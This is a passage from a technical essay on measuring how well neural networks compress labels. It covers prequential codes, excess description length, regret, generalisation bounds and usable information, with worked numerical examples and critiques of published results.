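for a model with d parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term is 7.8 million bits. If the formula held for neural networks, no network of that size could compress the labels of CIFAR-10. But networks don't satisfy the assumptions, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

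### Code lengths for image labels

Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits each code takes for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so they retrained it each time the number of labels doubled. For MNIST, the uniform code encodes the first 8 labels. A network trained on those 8 encodes the next 8, a network trained on 16 encodes the next 16, and so on. The last network, trained on 32,768 labels, encodes the remaining 27,232.

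| Code | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 166 |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The three rows for weights come from other researchers' networks and leave out the labels, which would add to the total. Even with the techniques engineers use to fit networks onto phones, the weights take far more bits than the labels they predict. The random subspace takes far fewer bits because it lets the weights vary in only a few hundred or a few thousand random directions. Bob can generate these directions from a shared random seed, so Alice sends one number per direction. For MNIST, 290 numbers at 32 bits each come to 9,280 bits, but that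 network classifies only 90% of test images correctly.

Blier and Ollivier report two different sets of results for the variational code. For MNIST, their main table gives 22,200 bits and 98.2% test accuracy, while their text and a second table give 24,100 bits and 95.5%. For CIFAR-10, both sets give 89,000 bits, but the accuracy is 66.5% in one and 61.6% in the other. They say the prequential code for MNIST is six times shorter than the variational code, which fits the 24,100 figure. In both sets, the variational code is shorter than the uniform code but much longer than the prequential code, whose networks reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10.

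The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. These figures include the extra bits Alice sends while the model is still learning, so the reduction is also evidence of mutual information between images and labels. No separate test set is needed, because each label is encoded by a model that has not been trained on it.

The poor variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier, because the variational method explicitly minimises a description length and ordinary training does not. They suggest several possible reasons without settling on one. For example, the simple bell curves used for β may fit the true distribution of good weights badly, or the optimisation may not find the best curves.

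The prequential code also has a weakness, which is that a large network trained on a few dozen images can be confidently wrong about the next ones. On CIFAR-10, the best network did worse than the uniform code on roughly the first 1,000 labels, and its later savings didn't make up for the extra bits until about label 5,000. Alice can reduce this early waste by using the uniform code or a small network at first and switching to the large network later. Telling Bob when to switch takes very few bits. Switching shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45,300 bits to 34,600 but made almost no difference on MNIST.

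### Random labels

Description length also penalises a network for fitting random labels, because any information in the weights adds to the total. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST to minimise the variational code length, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the true labels, the total fell below the length of the uniform code, and the weights accounted for about half of it. With random labels, the total settled at the uniform code's length, and the weights contained no information.

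They take this to show that networks which fit random labels have no information in their parameters. That is true of the network in their experiment, which had not memorised anything. But the weights of a network that has memorised random labels contain those labels, because Bob could recover them by running the network on the images. Such weights, though, almost certainly take as many bits to describe as the labels, since a program is unlikely to shorten random labels by more than a few bits.

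With a prequential code, memorisation doesn't help either, because the first 10,000 random labels contain no information about the next one. If the network gives one digit a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, it is right one time in ten, and each label takes about 8.8 bits to encode on average. The minimum is 3.32 bits, which the network achieves by giving all ten digits the same probability.

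### More weights than labels

The gap between labels and weights is even larger for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that became the standard test for image classifiers. A label takes log2 1,000 = 9.97 bits in the uniform code, so the 1.28 million training labels take about 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, has about 25.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take 820 million bits, 64 times as many as the labels. Even at one bit each, they would take twice as many bits as the labels. A two-part code would therefore have to describe the weights in less than half a bit each on average to save anything. If Alice sent the weights at full precision and the network then predicted every label perfectly, she would need 82 million labelled photographs for the code to be no longer than the labels themselves.

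The length of a prequential code doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Bob gets his weights by running a training program on images and labels he already has, and the program is about as long for a billion weights as for a thousand. A larger network lengthens the message only if it makes worse predictions during training.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, found that larger networks often predict better from the start. With the same kind of search over training settings, the code for ImageNet's labels took 3.39 million bits with ResNet-34, 3.19 million with ResNet-50 and 2.84 million with ResNet-101 (the number in each name is the number of layers). Narrowing a network on CIFAR-100 made the code longer throughout, even when it had few labels to learn from.

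They also changed the method. Instead of starting a new network for each block, they kept training one network on new examples mixed with old ones, and encoded each small batch just before training on it. After each batch they also adjusted the network's confidence by temperature scaling. They give their results in nats, which in bits are:

| Labels | Uniform code (thousands of bits) | Best earlier result | Bornschein and colleagues | Bits per label |
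|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.05 | 3.03 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | – | 125.5 | 2.51 |
| ImageNet | 12,800 | 4,790 | 2,780 | 2.17 |

Bornschein and colleagues describe their improvements over earlier work as large. For CIFAR-10, they compare their code with Blier and Ollivier's plain prequential code, which takes 45,300 bits, and theirs is 30% shorter. It is only 8% shorter than the version that switches between models. A good part of the gain also came from changes to the network. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, standardising the weights of the convolutional layers shortened the code from 46,700 bits to 38,100, and adding their other techniques shortened it to 33,600.

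The network with the shortest prequential code isn't always the most accurate at the end of training, because the code's length depends on how quickly the network learns from few labels as well as how well it predicts after many. On CIFAR-100, one network finished with a test error of 30.3%, while ordinary training on the complete data gave 28.3%.

### What the prequential code leaves unpaid

Bob can reproduce Alice's network only if they already share a good deal of information. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, and the inputs. The initial weights can be generated from a short random seed. The rest is a computer program, and researchers usually don't count its length.

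That omission matters for small datasets. A 5-kilobyte training script is 40,000 bits long, about ten times the length of the prequential code for MNIST's labels. The code saves 195,000 bits, so Alice would still save bits overall if she sent the script, but her compression ratio would be much lower. She would also have to send any software libraries that Bob lacked. For ImageNet, where the code saves about 10 million bits, the script's length is negligible.

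Researchers may also put information about the labels into the program by trying many designs and reporting the best. Correcting for this adds few bits to the description. If Bob has a numbered list of 250 training settings, which is how many Bornschein and colleagues tried in some of their searches, Alice can name the best in 8 bits. Naming one of a million designs takes 20 bits. An architecture that a whole field developed over years of work on the same few datasets is harder to account for, because nobody has a list of everything people tried.

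Pretrained weights are a much bigger exception. If Alice and Bob both start from a network already trained on other data, its weights are part of what they share. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) write that such a network has absorbed structure "for free". A network with 100 million weights at 16 bits each contains up to 1.6 billion bits that the message leaves out. If its earlier training data included the labels, the code could be almost empty. The code length is still correct for two people who both have the network, but it doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe the labels from scratch.

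Computation also doesn't count toward the length of the message. Bob has to repeat all of Alice's training, and his arithmetic has to match hers exactly, or he may decode a label wrongly and train on the mistake. In practice, researchers calculate the length without sending the message.

It is also unclear how much of a prequential code describes the model. Blier and Ollivier treat the code as containing the trained network because Bob ends up with it, but every bit in the message encodes a label. Yang and colleagues call their argument heuristic. They prove a version of it for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, under a further condition that can't be checked directly for deep networks.

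A recent alternative, *requential coding*, encodes the network itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it, and *Requential Coding* (2026) describes it in detail. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, especially for a large network trained on little data. In requential coding, a teacher network, usually trained on the real data, generates artificial examples. Alice sends these to Bob, who trains a student network on them. The number of bits needed to send each example is roughly the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. If both networks give heads and tails equal probability, sending a coin flip takes almost no bits, whereas a prequential code uses a whole bit. Bob ends up with a specific network without receiving its weights, and Alice can then use that network to encode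 the labels. In the comparisons in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prequential estimates of the information in a model were usually larger than requential ones, but the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

### Choosing inputs by description length

Bornschein and colleagues constructed a case in which description length is a clearer guide to choosing between models than loss on held-out data, which most engineers use. They laid three MNIST digits on top of each other, one in red, one in green and one in blue, and used the red digit as the label. They trained networks on 100,000 such images, giving them the red channel alone, red and green, or all three.

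After training on all the data, the three kinds of network had almost the same held-out loss, which gave no clear reason to prefer any of them. The prequential code was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter with the red channel alone. Most of this difference arose in the first 2,000 or so examples, when the other networks were still learning to ignore the green and blue digits. After that, the code length for each new label was nearly the same for all three. The result held for three network architectures.

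If code lengths count as evidence in Bayes' theorem, 300 nats correspond to odds of e^300 to 1 in favour of the red channel. These odds are very strong evidence that the extra channels slow down learning. But someone who already has 100,000 labels and only wants good predictions for similar images would do almost as well with the wrong network. Description length is the better guide when labels are scarce or when the goal is to find out which inputs matter.

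A prequential code also handles duplicates better than a random test set does. Bornschein and colleagues imagine a collection that contains every photograph three times. If a random tenth of it becomes the test set, about 99% of the test photographs have a copy in the training data, so a network that only memorises gets an almost perfect score. In a prequential code, that network still needs the full code length to encode the label of the first copy of every photograph, and these make up a third of all the labels.

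The preference for what is quick to learn can also cause errors. In the test with three digits, green and blue carried no information about the label. Marty and colleagues instead coloured single digits so that the colour was often, but not always, a clue to whether the digit was above or below 5. The colour is easier to learn than the shape, but the link between colour and label can disappear in new data. Suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits to learn and each label then takes 0.6 bits, while the shape rule takes 1,050 bits to learn and each label then takes 0.2 bits. The shape rule gives the shorter total message only when there are more than 2,500 labels.

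Networks behaved much as this calculation suggests. Marty and colleagues estimated the amount of data at which the shortest description would switch from one feature to another, and compared it with the amount at which trained networks began to rely more on the second feature. The estimated and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments, which also included small watermarks as a third clue. With too few labels, the colour rule is the shortest description of the data, so a learner that minimises description length will choose it.

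## What label compression says about learning and generalisation

Suppose Alice trains a network on 1,000 yes/no labels, half of them yes, and her prequential code takes 600 bits, 400 fewer than the uncompressed labels. Memorisation can't explain the saving, because she encodes each label before the network trains on it. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the expected code length of each label is the current network's expected cross-entropy on a fresh case. A network picked at random from the 1,000 stages of her training would therefore have an expected cross-entropy of 0.6 bits.

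The prequential code provides the most direct link between label compression and generalisation, which means predicting new cases well. The best such code for MNIST takes 0.05 bits per label. A classifier's error rate never exceeds its cross-entropy in bits, so a network picked at random from the training run that produced this code would be wrong on at most about 5% of new digits on average.

The 600 bits are harder to break down by source. Some are due to noise that no classifier could predict, and others are due to learning. Researchers have tried to isolate the bits due to learning by subtracting a reference length from the code length, but they disagree about which reference to use.

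### Three reference points

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, subtract the noise. Their *surplus description length* is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L_i - H(Y|X)\big]$$

where L_i is the expected cost of the i-th label. The sum has no last term because they want the whole cost of learning a task, however many labels that takes. Since H(Y|X) is usually unknown, they also let the user choose a tolerance ε and count only the cost above it.

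Two other measures take the final network as the reference. Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues use the excess description length, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, and Yang and colleagues use the prequential regret:

$$\text{excess description length} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

$$\text{prequential regret} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{train}}$$

Here L_test is the final network's cross-entropy on fresh labels, and L_train is its cross-entropy on the training labels. Suppose Alice's network has an L_test of 0.4 bits and an L_train of 0.05 bits, and the lowest possible cross-entropy on fresh labels is 0.35 bits. Suppose she also trains a second network on 1,000 yes/no labels chosen by coin flips, and it memorises them but gives yes a probability of 0.5 in every new case.

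| Quantity | Reference cost | Learnable labels (bits) | Random labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net saving | 1 bit per label, without the inputs | 400 | 0 |
| Surplus, over the first 1,000 labels | Lowest possible cross-entropy | 250 | 0 |
| Excess description length | Final cross-entropy on fresh labels | 200 | 0 |
| Prequential regret | Final cross-entropy on training labels | 550 | about 1,000 |

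The final network would save 600 bits on 1,000 fresh labels. Alice saves only 400 because her earlier networks were worse, and the 200-bit difference is the excess description length. If two training runs end with equally good networks, the one with the larger excess has the longer message.

The regret adds another 350 bits, because the final network predicts its training labels better than fresh ones:

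$$\text{regret} = \text{excess} + n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}})$$

Regret therefore counts both memorised detail and structure that carries over to new cases. On the coin flips, regret is as large as the labels themselves and the excess is zero. A large regret with almost no excess is a sign of memorisation.

Donoway and colleagues recommend random labels as a check, since the excess should then be near zero however long the training. But the check only works if the predictions are calibrated. If the final network gives its guesses a probability of 0.99, each new random label takes 3.33 bits on average to encode, and the excess is about −2,330 bits. If the networks are overconfident throughout training and Alice repairs the calibration at the end, the excess is about +2,330 bits, because the final network is better than the earlier ones even though the inputs carry no information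 about the labels.

### Why the number of labels matters

Whitney and colleagues compared representations and found that the number of labelled examples can change which one gives the shortest code for the labels. In their theoretical example, each input is a string of random binary digits, and the label indicates whether a secret subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. The learner receives one of two representations, either the raw digits or a noisy copy of the label.

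Suppose the string has 100 digits and the noisy copy is right nine times in ten. Every label then takes 0.469 bits to encode with the copy. A learner that solves the equations from the raw digits needs 1 bit for each label it can't yet deduce. After 100 such labels it can identify the secret subset, and the remaining labels take no bits. The copy gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and after that the raw digits do. With a tolerance of zero, the surplus is 100 bits for the raw digits and infinite for the copy.

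The same reversal happened with real data. The MNIST experiment compared raw pixels with the outputs of two networks, one trained to classify CIFAR-10 and one trained to compress and reconstruct digits. With 60 labels, the reconstruction network gave the shortest code, at 94 nats. With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR-10 network gave the shortest, at 2,165 nats, while the other two gave codes of about 4,900 and 5,000 nats.

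With a tolerance of 0.1 nats per label, the surplus was 261 nats for the CIFAR-10 network and 1,837 for raw pixels. The reconstruction network never reached the tolerance, so its surplus was known only to exceed 1,705 nats. With 60 labels, none of the three reached it, so it was too early to choose between them. The user sets the tolerance, and one who accepts a higher loss may prefer a different representation.

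### What the excess measures

Donoway and colleagues interpret the excess as the information about new cases that a network absorbs in training. They prove that it is never negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on fresh cases. When Alice encodes a label, her network hasn't been trained on it, so the label's expected code length is the network's current loss on fresh cases. Subtracting the final loss from each of these losses and adding up the differences gives the expected excess, and under the condition none of the differences is negative.

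The condition is a substantive assumption because it can fail when the learning rate is too high or when training continues long after a network has begun to overfit. In those cases, a negative average excess would mean that training had made the network worse at predicting new cases.

For an ideal learner, the cost of learning has an exact meaning. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, study a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every possible rule and updates these probabilities with each label. On average, its code for n labels takes as many bits as the labels' entropy given the inputs. Someone who already knew the rule R would need only the entropy given both inputs and rule. The difference is

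$$H(Y^n|X^n) - H(Y^n|X^n,R) = I(R;Y^n|X^n)$$

where X^n and Y^n are the complete lists of inputs and labels. The ideal learner's surplus over n labels is therefore exactly the information that the labels provide about the rule.

In real networks, the excess also grows when learning is slow, so it can greatly overstate how much a network has learned. Suppose the loss in two training runs starts at 1 bit per label and drops to 0.4 bits, after 100 labels in one run and after 500 in the other, which has a smaller learning rate. Over 1,000 labels, their excesses are 60 and 300 bits, even if the runs end with identical networks.

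A learner can also be trained to learn quickly. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, 2025) point out that models trained to predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, such as language models, already minimise a prequential code length. If the sequence is a list of inputs and labels, a model with a low total loss must find a rule from few examples. They argue that this favours simple rules as well as accurate ones. The argument requires training on many different tasks, since a learner trained on only one could memorise that task's labels in advance.

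### One decisive label, rare inputs and formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simple models to explain the excess. In one, there are two possible rules, which give opposite answers for every input, so a single example settles which is correct. Of 1,000 labels, the first takes 1 bit to encode and the other 999 take none. The excess is 1 bit and the net saving is 999 bits, so a very small amount of information can make a large difference to predictions.

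They also write that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. That is impossible, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. A single label can provide many bits only if it was improbable. For example, suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts yes for some input and the rest predict no. A yes would identify the rule and take 10 bits to send, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so the label provides 0.011 bits on average.

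A rule for rare inputs that saves 1 bit on 1% of cases lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so it barely affects the excess, even if those cases matter a great deal to someone.

A task may also consist of many separate facts. Suppose there are 100, all equally common, and each costs 1 bit until the network has seen it once and nothing afterwards. Their formula then gives:

| Training labels | Excess (bits) | Excess per label (bits) |
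|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

After 10 labels, the network has learned roughly ten facts, but they seldom come up in new cases. The excess per label rises until the network has learned most of the facts, then falls because further labels repeat what it has already learned.

Learning an answer format can distort these figures. A language model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which lowers its loss without improving its answers. Donoway and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the bits used to encode the answer itself.

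### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

The excess was developed to find out whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out (elicits) an ability it already has. This matters for safety, because a dangerous ability that a few examples can elicit is easier to misuse than one that takes a large dataset to teach. Testing a model before fine-tuning may not distinguish the two cases, because a model can fail the test even if it has the ability.

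They expect elicitation to resemble the example with two rules, in which the total excess is small compared with the improvement and the excess per label falls from the start. Teaching should resemble the example with 100 facts, in which the excess per label first rises.

*Bits That Count* reports experiments on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance, and elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching. Donoway and colleagues also taught models a skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, and then measured how much information a related task required. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the shape of a curve because they knew which models had the skill.

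*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead restricts how many parameters fine-tuning can change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. Because so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, the models must already have had most of what they needed.

But a small excess doesn't always mean that the network already had the ability. A network that has never answered "blue" to every question can learn to do so from one or two examples. The excess measures how much information was missing, given the starting network and the training method, and some new behaviours take little information to describe.

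The amount of information also affects how well *adapters* work, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays unchanged. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter on random data, which can be compressed only through memorisation. Limited storage capacity therefore probably doesn't explain the low threshold for elicitation.

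Even a large excess doesn't guarantee good predictions when the distribution changes, because "fresh cases" means cases like those in training. Marty and colleagues show that more data can make this problem worse. Suppose the shape of a digit is a reliable clue to its label, while a large collection of watermarks predicts the label slightly better, but only in the places where the training data come from. Learning the watermarks takes many bits, so with a moderate number of labels the shortest description leaves them out. With enough labels, the watermarks save more bits than they take to learn, and the network then uses them and does worse in new places.

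### From a short description to a guarantee

Under some conditions, a short description of a classifier guarantees a low error rate on fresh cases. Suppose Alice and Bob fix a code for classifiers before they see any labels. A classifier with error rate e gets n independent training labels right with probability (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). They accept a total probability δ of being misled and give each classifier with an L-bit description a share of 2^(−L)δ. The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that gets all the training labels right satisfies

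$$e \le \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a classifier with a 100-bit description has an error rate of at most 7.2%. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the bound rises to 70%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that has memorised 1,000 coin flips needs about that many bits, so the bound rightly doesn't guarantee that it will do better than guessing on new flips.

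*PAC-Bayes bounds* extend this idea to classifiers that make some training errors and to distributions over weights. They replace L with the divergence between a distribution fixed in advance and the one that training produces. This divergence is also the net length of the weights in the variational code.

For a network with millions of weights, such a bound can easily exceed 100%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes how researchers lowered such bounds, mostly by compressing trained networks. One bound from 2022 limits the error rate of an ImageNet classifier to 40.9%. That is far above the error rates such networks reach in tests, but well below the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

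Large language models have far more weights, so researchers count only the bits needed to describe how fine-tuning changed them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this change and the pretrained model are enough to reconstruct the fine-tuned model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the idea to models that grade other models' answers. It rounds and compresses a small adapter and uses the compressed length as L. The pretrained model adds nothing to L because it is fixed in advance. But the guarantee would not hold if the pretrained model's training data included the cases used to calculate the bound.

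### Regret as a description of the weights

Yang and colleagues try to get a guarantee without compressing any weights, by using the prequential regret as a description length. Let θ be the trained weights, and X and Y the complete lists of training inputs and labels. They prove that, under a condition, the expected regret is at least

$$I(Y;\theta|X) + D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{preq}})$$

The first term is the information that the weights contain about the labels, given the inputs. If training is deterministic, this equals the entropy of the weights given the inputs. The second term is the average number of extra bits the prequential code uses compared with a code based on the true probabilities.

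The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could infer from the weights, knowing the training procedure and the true distribution. Yang and colleagues expect networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly to typically meet this condition.

It is much stricter than that, because each of the two distributions adds up to one over all possible lists of labels. The network's probability can therefore be at least as high for every list that might have produced the weights only if the two distributions are equal. For instance, if two lists are equally likely to lead to the same weights, the network must give each a probability of 1/2, which a network that fits one of them almost perfectly can't do.

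A slightly weaker bound holds without this condition. The weights can't contain more than H(Y|X) bits of information about the labels, and any code for the labels averages at least that many bits. So I(Y;θ|X) is at most the expected prequential code length, which is the regret plus the code length of the training labels under the final network. In Alice's case, this raises the limit only from 550 bits to 600.

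Even so, this quantity measures only how much the weights depend on noise in the labels, and leaves out the structure the network has learned. It isn't the number of bits Alice would need to describe her network to Bob, because it assumes a reader who knows the true probabilities p(y|x). If the inputs determine the labels, such a reader could work out the labels and repeat the training without any message, so the description length would be zero.

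Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test errors when m + n labelled cases are divided at random into m for training and n for testing. The bound is uninformative because it allows every test prediction to be wrong, even when the regret is zero. Their proof describes both the weights and the choice of training cases, and there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ possible choices. If a classifier is right on m cases and wrong on the other n, a random division puts all its errors in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The bound rules out only results less probable than a threshold, and the threshold is always below this value. A second bound, for training that involves randomness, has the same problem.

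### Correlations between regret and generalisation

The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying settings such as network depth and weight decay. They compared the regret with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test performance. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92 whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors, and the best of the other measures reached 0.84 and 0.72. On CIFAR-100, the correlations with regret were again at least 0.9.

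Regret per label equals the excess per label plus the loss gap, so part of its correlation with the loss gap is arithmetic. If the excess were the same in every run, that correlation would be exactly 1. The gap in errors doesn't appear in this equation, so its correlation of 0.92 with regret per label is better evidence.

Regret needs no separate test set, but it is not surprising that it tracks test performance. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the regret is nearly the whole prequential code length, which adds up the network's losses on labels it had not yet seen. Runs that do badly on these labels during training will usually do badly on test data too.

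The 540 runs also cover only 27 combinations of settings, each repeated 20 times with different random seeds and subsets. The correlation shows that regret ranks similar networks well on the same task, but not that lowering regret would improve generalisation or that a given regret means the same thing for a different dataset. Yang and colleagues also don't compare regret with the simplest alternative, the loss on the last block of labels before the network trains on them. That comparison would show whether adding up the earlier losses helps.

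## Information that a limited learner cannot use

Mutual information is the most Alice can save per label if Bob has unlimited computing power. Suppose she wants to send him spam labels for a list of emails, but he has only encrypted copies. He doesn't know the key, which is the same for every email, and he can't break the cipher. The encrypted emails contain as much information about the labels as the originals do, but Bob can't use it, so Alice saves nothing.

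Examples like this lead to a serious objection to making mutual information the goal of a classifier. Encryption with a fixed key is reversible. If X is an email and g(X) its encrypted version, then g(X) is a function of X, so by the data processing inequality it can't have more information about the label than X has. But X is also a function of g(X), so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and

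$$I(g(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$$

The same is true of any reversible scrambling, such as rearranging the pixels of every image in one fixed order.

Encryption changes a limited learner's predictions. Suppose half the emails are spam, and a network trained on the originals saves 0.9 bits per label. If the cipher also hides the emails' lengths and no two emails are alike, the same network trained on the encrypted versions can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/2, which saves nothing. The mutual information is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure what this learner can extract.

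The bits saved still equal I(X;Y) minus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. For the encrypted emails, that divergence is as large as I(X;Y), so the classifier saves no bits. A lower cross-entropy would still mean a shorter message, but the learner cannot approach the limit set by I(X;Y).

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The same gap can arise without secrecy if a classifier is too simple. Let the input be two independent fair bits, a and b, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The bits determine the label, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. A decision tree that splits on one attribute at a time has trouble with this pattern.

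A linear logistic classifier computes a score s from the bits and turns it into a probability:

$$s = w_0 + w_1a + w_2b, \qquad q(1|a,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Encoding a label then takes log2(1 + e^u) bits, where u is −s if the label is 1 and s if it is 0. The values of u for the four possible inputs add up to zero for any choice of weights. Because log2(1 + e^u) is convex, the average number of bits is lowest when all four values are zero. The classifier then gives every label a probability of 1/2, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and it does not compress the labels.

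Now add the product ab as a third input. The score

$$s = t\,(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$$

equals t when the label is 1 and −t when it is 0. With t = 2 the classifier saves 0.817 bits per label, and with t = 5 it saves 0.990. The saving approaches 1 bit as t grows. The mutual information was 1 bit all along, because anyone who has a and b can multiply them.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a family V of predictors. Each predictor f in the family takes either an input x or an empty input ∅ and returns a probability for every label. The family has two entropies, which are the lowest average code lengths that its members can reach without the input and with it:

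$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f\in V} E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in V} E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The symbol inf stands for the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The *V-information*, or usable information, is the difference:

$$I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)$$

For the exclusive-or, the V-information for linear logistic classifiers is 0 bits when the inputs are a and b alone, and 1 bit when their product is included. When H_V(Y) is fixed, minimising cross-entropy within V is still the same goal as shortening Alice's message and extracting usable information. The objection therefore changes the limit on how many bits a classifier can save, but the equivalence still holds.

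The family must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*, which means that a predictor may always ignore the input. If some member gives a particular set of probabilities for any input, the family must also contain a member that gives those probabilities for every input, including the empty one. If a family's only member gave the result of the nine-in-ten test a probability of 0.9999, and answered 0.5 when there was no result, its V-information would be −0.329 bits. Optional ignorance rules out such families, so V-information is never negative, and it is zero if inputs and labels are independent.

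V-information can still be larger than the mutual information. Suppose the predictors in V can only give a label a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Encoding a balanced yes/no label then takes 3.33 bits on average without the test and 0.68 with it, so the V-information is 2.65 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of entropy. The V-information is this large because the predictors do so badly without the test. If V includes a predictor that always gives the true label frequencies, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and V-information can't exceed I(X;Y).

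Several familiar quantities are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible function, V-information is mutual information. If the label is a number and V consists of linear regressions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is the variance that the best regression explains, times a constant that depends on the choice of unit.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can change when the input and the label are swapped. A linear classifier that is given a and b saves no bits when predicting their exclusive-or. But one that is given the exclusive-or can rule out two of the four possible pairs, which saves 1 bit when predicting the pair. Xu and colleagues connect this asymmetry with cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute but seem very hard to reverse.

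They also prove how accurately a sample of n cases can estimate V-information. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

$$4R_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \text{ nats}$$

Here R_n measures how well the family can fit random noise on n cases, and the logarithms of all its probabilities lie between −B and B. If no probability is below 0.01, B is about 4.6. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) with 10,000 cases and 0.036 bits with a million. The guarantee is loose, but it holds for inputs with any number of dimensions, provided the family is simple enough to keep R_n small.

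### How processing can help

Processing the input can increase V-information. Suppose a linear classifier is given only the product ab. The product is 1 in a quarter of cases, and the label is then always 0. In the other cases, the label is 1 two-thirds of the time. The classifier can therefore save 0.311 bits per label, whereas it could save none when given a and b separately.

| Input | Mutual information with the label (bits) | Information usable by a linear classifier (bits) |
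|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| a, b and ab | 1 | 1 |

Replacing a and b with their product removes more than two thirds of the mutual information but increases the usable information. Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Checklist* that there is no violation, because a feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two groups use "information" in different senses, and Shannon's inequality holds in all these cases.

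The inequality can fail for V-information because a limited Bob may be unable to do the processing himself. If V contains every predictor that first processes the input in a certain way and then applies a member of V, that processing can't increase V-information.

This explains what the hidden layers of a neural network do. The last step is usually a linear classifier, which can use very little of the information in raw pixels, so the earlier layers have to turn that information into a form the classifier can use.

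### Easy and hard cases

V-information is an average over cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the contribution of a single case, the *pointwise V-information*:

$$\text{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input, and g′ is the best one with it. For the nine-in-ten test, a label that agrees with the result has a PVI of 0.848 bits, and one that disagrees has −2.322 bits. A negative value means that the label takes more bits to encode with the input than without it.

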